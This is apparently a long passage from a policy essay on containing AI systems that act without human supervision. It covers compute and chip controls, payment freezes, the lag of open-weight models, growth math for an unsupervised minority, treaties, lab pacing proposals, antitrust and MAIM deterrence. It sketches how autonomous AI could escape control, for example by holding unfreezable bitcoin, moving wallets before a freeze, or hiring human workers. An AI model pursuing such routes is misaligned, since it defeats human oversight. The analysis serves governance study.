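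In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large AI training projects. Two years later it had not adopted the rule. Customer checks would make it harder for an AI system to grow large but would do little to stop it from starting. If the three biggest companies refused to serve the system, the rest of the market would still have far more servers than it needed, and some small providers accept cryptocurrency without asking for a name.

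Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium and want governments to track shipments, keep inventories and have chips report where they are. A chip can prove it is near a trusted server by quickly answering a signal from it. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location checks for exported chips.

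US law already limits exports of advanced chips to China. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei supported these limits but called smuggling rampant. Tracking chips would also miss home computers. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research institute Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year. Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies of an AI system run at once, but not how capable each copy is.

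### Money, identity and people

Banks in most countries must identify their customers, so a program cannot easily open an account without a person or company behind it. It can, however, create a stablecoin wallet in seconds without anyone's permission. But two companies, Tether and Circle, had issued more than 80 per cent of all stablecoins at the end of 2025, and both can freeze the coins in a particular wallet. The GENIUS Act, an American law enacted in July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order, and takes effect by January 2027.

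Some companies that issue digital coins can freeze them. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' coins to hide who paid whom. Nobody could switch the program off, but Circle, which issues one of the coins people used with it, froze those held in the program's wallets. The program kept running with other currencies, and in 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. An AI system could try to avoid a freeze by holding bitcoin, which no company issues or can freeze, or by moving its savings to a new wallet before an order arrived. It would still need to find suppliers who accepted the money.

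Websites and customers could refuse to deal with AI agents that don't identify themselves. In October 2025 Visa introduced a voluntary system in which shopping agents sign their requests with a cryptographic key, so that shops can recognise agents Visa has approved. Researchers led by Alan Chan proposed in 2024 that each running copy of an AI system carry an identifier linked to information such as who is responsible for it. Such identifiers would achieve little unless most customers refused agents without them.

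Human labor is the hardest resource to restrict. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, hired its employees, and anyone with a phone could work for a similar system. The few companies that make general-purpose robots could refuse to sell them, but a program that can pay wages does not need robots. To stop it from hiring people, governments would have to cut off its money or punish those who work for it, and many workers might not know that their employer was a program.

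### Models that nobody can recall

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

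Nobody can do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can also remove such a model's safeguards by training it further (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The remaining protection is that the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. In a ranking from 1 September 2026 in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

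Estimates of the lag range from about four to ten months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, and Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete. In October, Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

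*How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models lag by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers may be training their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions, so the longer estimate is probably a better guide to the lag on unfamiliar work.

A single impressive release can also mislead. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which ranked above a recent Anthropic flagship on the comparison site Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest leading models.

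If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the best closed model can handle tasks 2.2 times as long as the best open model can when open models lag by four months, and 4.7 times as long when they lag by eight. During the lag, only companies that can refuse a customer supply the newest abilities, and defenders can use those abilities first. But a business that needs a fixed level of ability only has to wait until open models reach that level, and can then do without those companies. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could already do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

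Defenders do not always use the time well. When the developers of the Firefox web browser fix a security flaw, they can publish the corrected code before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If closed models could do this six or seven months earlier, the developers had half a year to eliminate the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, but they had not done so.

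Governments could try to lengthen the lag. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei blames part of the Chinese progress on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of their conversations with its models, which makes it harder to extract the models' reasoning. The American government had not blacklisted Chinese developers for distillation by then, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

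China may have more influence over the lag than the United States, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to let companies release basic models freely, review the most capable ones and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and access through websites and apps. If China stopped new releases, the lag would grow, but everyone could keep using the models already released.

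American pre-release testing exempts American open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. Under the framework that the White House showed companies in August, developers voluntarily submit closed models with the strongest cyber abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption. American open-weight models may lose the exemption if their abilities improve sharply.

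Anthropic's statement instead calls for compulsory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release a model more widely in stages as they demonstrate its safety. Either proposal could stop a dangerous model before anyone downloads it, but neither would stop someone from letting a model that passed the tests act without human approval. A model that is safe under supervision can still make serious mistakes when it acts alone.

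### How a cap changes growth

Suppose supervised AI systems have 99 per cent of the world's computing power and grow at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, so their computing power multiplies by about 1.65 each year. Unsupervised systems have the other 1 per cent and grow at a rate of 1.5 a year, so theirs multiplies by about 4.5. The growth advantage in the replacement equation is then 1, and the unsupervised systems reach half the total in 4.6 years.

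If suppliers refuse enough requests to halve the unsupervised systems' growth rate, that rate falls to 0.75 and their advantage over the other group falls to 0.25. If suppliers cut the rate by two-thirds, both groups grow equally fast. Suppliers could also impose a firm cap of 2 per cent on the unsupervised systems' share of the total.

| Unsupervised share of computing power | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
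|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| Suppliers halve the growth rate | 1.6% | 3.4% | 11% |
| Suppliers cut it by two-thirds | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Firm cap of 2 per cent | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Controls with many gaps can therefore achieve a lot, provided the unsupervised systems are not growing too fast. If these systems grow at a yearly rate g and the rest grow at 0.5, suppliers have to cut the unsupervised systems' growth rate by a fraction 1 − 0.5/g to keep their share constant. The careless program in an earlier example grew by 2 per cent a day, or about 7.2 a year. Suppliers would have to cut that rate by 93 per cent, or find and shut down nearly 2 per cent of all copies every day and prevent the population from growing in any other way. Either way, they would have to recognise the copies quickly.

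A cap set as a share of total computing power also lets the minority's computing power grow. If the total grows by a factor of 1.65 each year, 2 per cent of it will be about 12 times as large after five years. Better software will also let the same chips do more. The minority could therefore gain enough computing power to build a dangerous weapon, even though the cap keeps it small compared with the majority.

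### Containing a small minority

A majority with 98 per cent of the computing power could run 49 supervised systems for every unsupervised one. It could also use newer models, share warnings about fraud and buy up the supplies that the minority needs. If the two groups compete only for customers and their systems are equally productive, the minority cannot serve more than a small part of the market. This is the best argument for containment, which does not require the majority to persuade or even identify everyone who disagrees.

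A large share of resources is less useful when attack costs less than defence. If an attack costs $1,000 and preventing it costs $200,000, the majority needs 200 times the minority's resources to keep up, but it has only 49 times as much. The attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, though nobody measured what it would have cost to prevent them. Defence can also cost less than attack in computer security, because one corrected program protects everyone who installs it, and the majority can search for flaws before it publishes the code.

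Anthropic's statement is more pessimistic about biology. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences could take years to reach everyone. In that case, a majority with 98 per cent of the computing power could contain the minority economically and still suffer a catastrophe.

Containment also fails if a government shelters the minority. A state that wants better weapons or more revenue could supply chips, electricity and bank accounts to systems that other countries refuse to serve. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to deter dangerous state projects by threatening to sabotage them, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. This might work against one enormous project that many states fear, but it is a poor way to stop a few thousand rented servers. Bombing another country's data centre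 could also start a war.

The majority might even have to stop requiring human approval to defend itself. If unsupervised systems attempt 1,000 break-ins an hour and an analyst needs ten minutes to assess each, the defenders need 167 analysts on duty at all times, and twice as many if the attempts double. The defenders will probably let AI respond alone, as navies let guns shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for an order.

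Defenders can limit what they delegate to AI. They might let software block a connection for an hour without approval, but let only a person order a counterattack or shut down a hospital's network. Like the limits on automated trading, this would preserve human control. But if attackers learned to do their damage within those limits, defenders would face pressure to widen them. In that case, a minority that never had more than 2 per cent of the computing power could still cause almost everyone else to stop supervising AI.

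### Concentrated power and surveillance

Anyone who can deny computing power and money to an AI system can also deny them to people. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic messages, although no court had convicted it of a crime. WikiLeaks later said the block had cost it 95 per cent of its revenue. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers against protesting truck drivers and their supporters, and banks froze more than 200 accounts. Two years later a federal judge ruled that the government's use of those powers was unjustified.

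Governments have begun to take similar powers over AI. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, a CNBC report from July 2026, describes officials deciding which companies may use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The licence order against Anthropic also shows that a control can require surveillance, because a company must check everyone's nationality to exclude foreigners.

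Open-weight models protect their users against this kind of power. No company can cut off a dissident who runs a model at home, or read what the dissident asks it. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that only these models allow activists to fight authoritarianism. *Responsibility follows control* warns that restrictions might mainly concentrate power in the largest AI laboratories. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access by requiring developers to check their customers.

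Companies with a large stake in the outcome make the same case. In a July 2026 letter, they asked American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. OpenAI and Google signed within a day of publication, but Anthropic and Amazon had not signed when ComplexDiscovery reported on the letter. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Nvidia, which hosted a copy of the letter, sells chips to people who run open models.

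The objection is strong because these controls would not bind the people who operate them. A cloud company could refuse someone else's unsupervised AI while running its own without approval, and a government could exempt its army. The public would then have less control over AI than before, even if fewer AI systems acted alone. So a law creating such controls would have to cover suppliers and officials too, and let courts review their refusals.

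Some proposals are meant to limit the controls to what safety requires. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but wants developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks. A cloud company could check only customers who rent thousands of chips, which would leave most people alone but miss small programs. In 2024, researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. Websites could use these to exclude unidentified AI without tracking every user, though issuers could still refuse someone a credential.

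Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who criticised the Automaton, wants people to rely more on defences that need no central authority. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he called for faster work on technologies such as better indoor air filtering, which makes it harder for any virus to spread, and software mathematically proven to be free of certain flaws. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues that governments should preserve both open and closed models so that defensive AI tools can spread widely. In its statement, Anthropic doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and calls for tests to settle the question.

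These technologies would help most where attack takes fewer resources than defence, and they don't create a list of people who could be cut off. They would do nothing about an unsupervised AI freight broker that offers customers faster quotes without hacking anything.

Buterin later proposed a stronger measure in case defence and liability law were not enough. Large AI chips would need a new authorisation every week, signed by three international bodies. In an emergency, the bodies could withhold it and cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each authorisation would work for all such chips or for none, so nobody could use the system to cut off one company or country. The bodies therefore could not single out unsupervised AI, and withholding authorisation would stop the nine cautious freight firms' systems along with the tenth's.

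## Agreements among companies and among states

A cloud company that refuses unsupervised AI may lose customers to a competitor that accepts it, and a country that taxes such AI may lose business to its neighbour. Companies and governments could avoid this by acting together. Any agreement to keep people in charge needs four parts: a definition of the forbidden conduct, a way to detect breaches, a response to them, and a rule for those who never join. The ten freight firms, for example, might forbid any contract that no manager has read, let an auditor inspect their records, fine violators, and refuse to share loads with a firm that stays outside. The rule for outsiders matters most because the argument starts with a minority that the majority cannot persuade.

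### Promises that depend on what others do

In the stag hunt among ten firms, each earns $400 a day if all keep human approval. If one firm drops it, each other firm earns $150 by keeping approval or $213 by dropping it too. The owners could sign a contract that binds nobody until all ten have signed, so an owner risks nothing by signing. Once all ten sign, no firm gains by cheating, since the first to drop approval would earn only $375.

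Suppose the tenth owner values the independence of AI for its own sake, as much as an extra $300 a day. If the others keep approval, dropping it is worth $675 to the tenth owner and keeping it is worth $400. The tenth owner therefore never signs, and a contract that requires all ten signatures never takes effect. If the other nine sign without the tenth, each can raise its earnings from $150 to $213 by dropping approval too. Promises to keep approval "as long as everybody else does" no longer bind anyone, because the tenth owner has dropped it.

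The nine firms can still keep their agreement if membership is worth more than $63 a day to each of them. A large customer might buy only from firms that keep approval, or the members might share trucks only with one another. If this adds $100 a day, a member that keeps approval earns $250 and has no reason to follow the tenth firm, whatever the tenth owner believes. Owners can also promise to keep approval as long as at least 80 per cent of firms do, so that one enthusiast does not lead the others to abandon it.

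### How earlier agreements dealt with outsiders

Without the single world authority that Bostrom imagined, nobody can force every country to join a treaty. Three earlier agreements took effect without everyone, and their members then put pressure on the rest.

| Agreement | Needed to take effect | Pressure on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987), on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption | Members restrict trade in the chemicals with them |
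| SOLAS convention (1974), on safety at sea | 25 countries with half of the world's merchant tonnage | Members' ports inspect their ships |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | Suppliers restrict nuclear exports to them |

The Montreal Protocol came closest to having no outsiders. From 1990 members banned imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members, and later exports to them. A country that stayed out could keep its factories but lost most of its foreign market, and its losses grew as more countries joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives these restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's success. It also helped that richer members agreed in 1990 to pay for poorer countries to switch to other chemicals. China and India joined within two years, and by 2009 every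 member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

Conditions for that treaty were unusually good. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. No similar test can detect whether a company lets AI make contracts that no manager has read.

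Shipping resembles the competition to register AI-run companies. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country it has no other connection to, an arrangement known as a flag of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half of the world's shipping capacity. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed to inspect visiting ships whatever their flag. They detain unsafe ships and can ban repeat offenders from their ports. This gave Liberia and the Marshall Islands a strong reason to raise their standards, and both now have good inspection records.

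Governments could treat AI-run companies the same way and require human approval in every company that sells to local customers, wherever it is registered. But this would be harder to enforce, because an AI freight broker can reach its customers by email and doesn't have to enter a port as a ship does. Those outside an agreement can also trade with one another. Since 2022, a "shadow fleet" of old tankers, some under false flags, has carried Russian oil to buyers in countries that do not apply Western sanctions.

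Nuclear weapons show that a minority of countries can stay outside an agreement for decades without all the others following. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, all have nuclear weapons. Pakistan followed its rival India, but Germany and Japan had American protection and didn't build their own. Members have been inconsistent in punishing outsiders. Supplier countries began to coordinate their export restrictions after India's first nuclear test in 1974, but in 2008 they made an exception for India, which had become a valuable partner. A large country that let AI act without supervision might also be exempted from penalties.

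### What AI companies have proposed

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, says there should be "evolving limits" on how far AI's intelligence exceeds people's, and that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each one. The proposal is meant to keep cautious companies from falling behind. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

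This proposal outlines only the first of the four parts an agreement needs. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also have no rule for companies that never join. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the post, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on an opening offer, which normally leaves the numbers to negotiation.

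The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier that developers stay within common limits, based partly on perplexity, until they could monitor AI better.

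*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains why the figure is hard to compare between companies. Models divide text into units called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a model gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance and treats it as one token, the perplexity is 8. If it splits the word into three tokens and gives each a one-in-two chance, the perplexity is 2, although the prediction is equally good.

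Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to the measure, perplexity, on three grounds, including that it reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the later reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which predicts text better than OpenAI's o3 but scores only 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore stop the weaker model first.

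Companies could also make the figure look worse without weakening the model. They might shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from people's intentions. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure autonomy. The owner of the tenth freight firm can run a modest model without approval, while the other nine review every step of a stronger one. A limit on capability would still slow the cascade, because AI that makes more errors gives firms less reason to stop requiring approval. But if existing models are good enough for freight quotes, a limit on future models would come too late for that market.

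An agreement among developers also does not bind their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep every promise to each other while a million businesses let their AI systems act without asking for approval. Developers could forbid this in their terms of use, but they would have to enforce the ban, and it would not cover people who run open-weight models.

AI companies have begun to show some restraint without a formal agreement. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first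 stage of training for Anthropic's next models. If the race is a stag hunt, such steps can give each company the confidence it needs that the others will also hold back. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) instead describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, the steps would not last without penalties.

### The antitrust problem

A company's conditional promise to hold back works only if its rivals know about it, but making the promise publicly also creates evidence of collusion. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They seek triple damages and a court order.

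*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the case rests almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver of antitrust law. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the risk, and that the decision to go ahead proves intent.

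Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. If the ten freight owners agreed to keep approval, their customers would lose the one-minute quote and might pay higher prices. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work.

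The request for an exemption found some support in Congress, where senators sought to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) called the request a ruse. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in the lead can benefit from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, even if its fears are sincere.

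The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down for safety as ordinary cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Lawyers disagree. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent even a verified, coordinated pause. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill to protect legitimate joint work on security. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law allows more coordination than the dispute suggests.

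A law requiring every firm to keep human approval would avoid most of this difficulty, because firms would not have to agree with one another to obey it. American antitrust law also generally allows competitors to lobby for such a law together, so the freight owners could ask a legislature to impose the rule that they might not be allowed to adopt by private contract.

### Checking whether people still supervise AI

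Inspectors can find chips and large training runs, because few factories make the chips and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Aguirre therefore proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, which governments could verify through the chip supply chain. These caps would limit how much AI runs, but they would not control whether anybody reviews its decisions. The same model on the same chips can wait for a manager's approval or act without it. The difference may be one software setting, so an owner could turn the approval requirement back on before an inspection.

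Approval records are weak evidence of human review, because a script can click "approve" and a tired clerk leaves the same record as a careful one. Staff numbers are harder to fake. If a firm reports 10,000 approvals a day and employs three reviewers on eight-hour shifts, the reviewers spent less than nine seconds on each decision on average. An inspector can use such figures to show that some reviews were impossible, but not that the others were real. Inspectors could test the quality of review at a freight firm by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them, but no army would let a rival insert false targets into its command system.

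When breaches are hard to detect, penalties must be large. In the prisoner's dilemma between two firms, a firm gains up to $63 a day by dropping approval. If an inspector visits on one random day in 100 and recognises half of all breaches, the fine must exceed $12,600 to deter this. If firms learn to hide breaches and the inspector recognises only one in ten, it must exceed $63,000. A small firm may be unable to pay that much, and no authority exists to collect a fine from states.

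Evaluators who work inside a company would see how it normally operates as well as what it prepares for a visit. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that such evaluators monitor, among other things, how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions. Monitoring this comes much closer to measuring human control than perplexity does.

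Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from these evaluators. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A rival deciding whether to keep its own promise would have to take METR's word. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine code on site and report only whether a project complies, though they call the idea speculative. Either method might work for a handful of AI developers, but hardly for every business that uses their models.

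### What governments have proposed

On the day OpenAI published its proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Unlike the companies' limits, the compact would address control directly.

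The G20's members produce about 85 per cent of the world's economic output, more than enough to put pressure on outsiders as the Montreal Protocol's members did. But the group works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. If they did, Britain would be asking other countries to accept a duty it had not yet imposed on its own companies.

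The American position is unfavourable to an agreement but does not rule one out. In early November, according to Reuters, President Trump said that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Taken at face value, the first remark describes a stag hunt, in which the United States would accept limits if it could be confident that China had accepted them too.

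China has supported international declarations and institutions more readily than binding limits. In February 2025 it signed the statement of the Paris AI summit, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. The statement did not require any country to keep a person in charge. Later that year, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments last among his three steps and stresses how hard it would be to verify compliance. The talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, give little reason to expect a quick result.

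### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has less reason to try. The rivals might start by spying, then secretly spoil a training run, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

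This idea is attractive because it offers a way to respond to a state that refuses to sign any agreement. To keep such a response from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments build data centres far from cities, accept inspections and make clear in advance how they would escalate. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

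In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that states may not be able to see how close a rival is to a breakthrough. Even fairly good spying could lead to many mistaken attacks. If 5 projects in 100 are dangerous and spies judge each project with 90% accuracy, they will identify about 14 as dangerous, and roughly two-thirds of those will be harmless. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, but states must sabotage a rival's project before they are certain it is dangerous, which rewards whoever acts first.

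Sabotage may only delay a determined state. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium. The threat of sabotage would also do little to stop a country from registering AI-run companies or letting existing models choose targets for cheap drones, because neither needs a special data centre.
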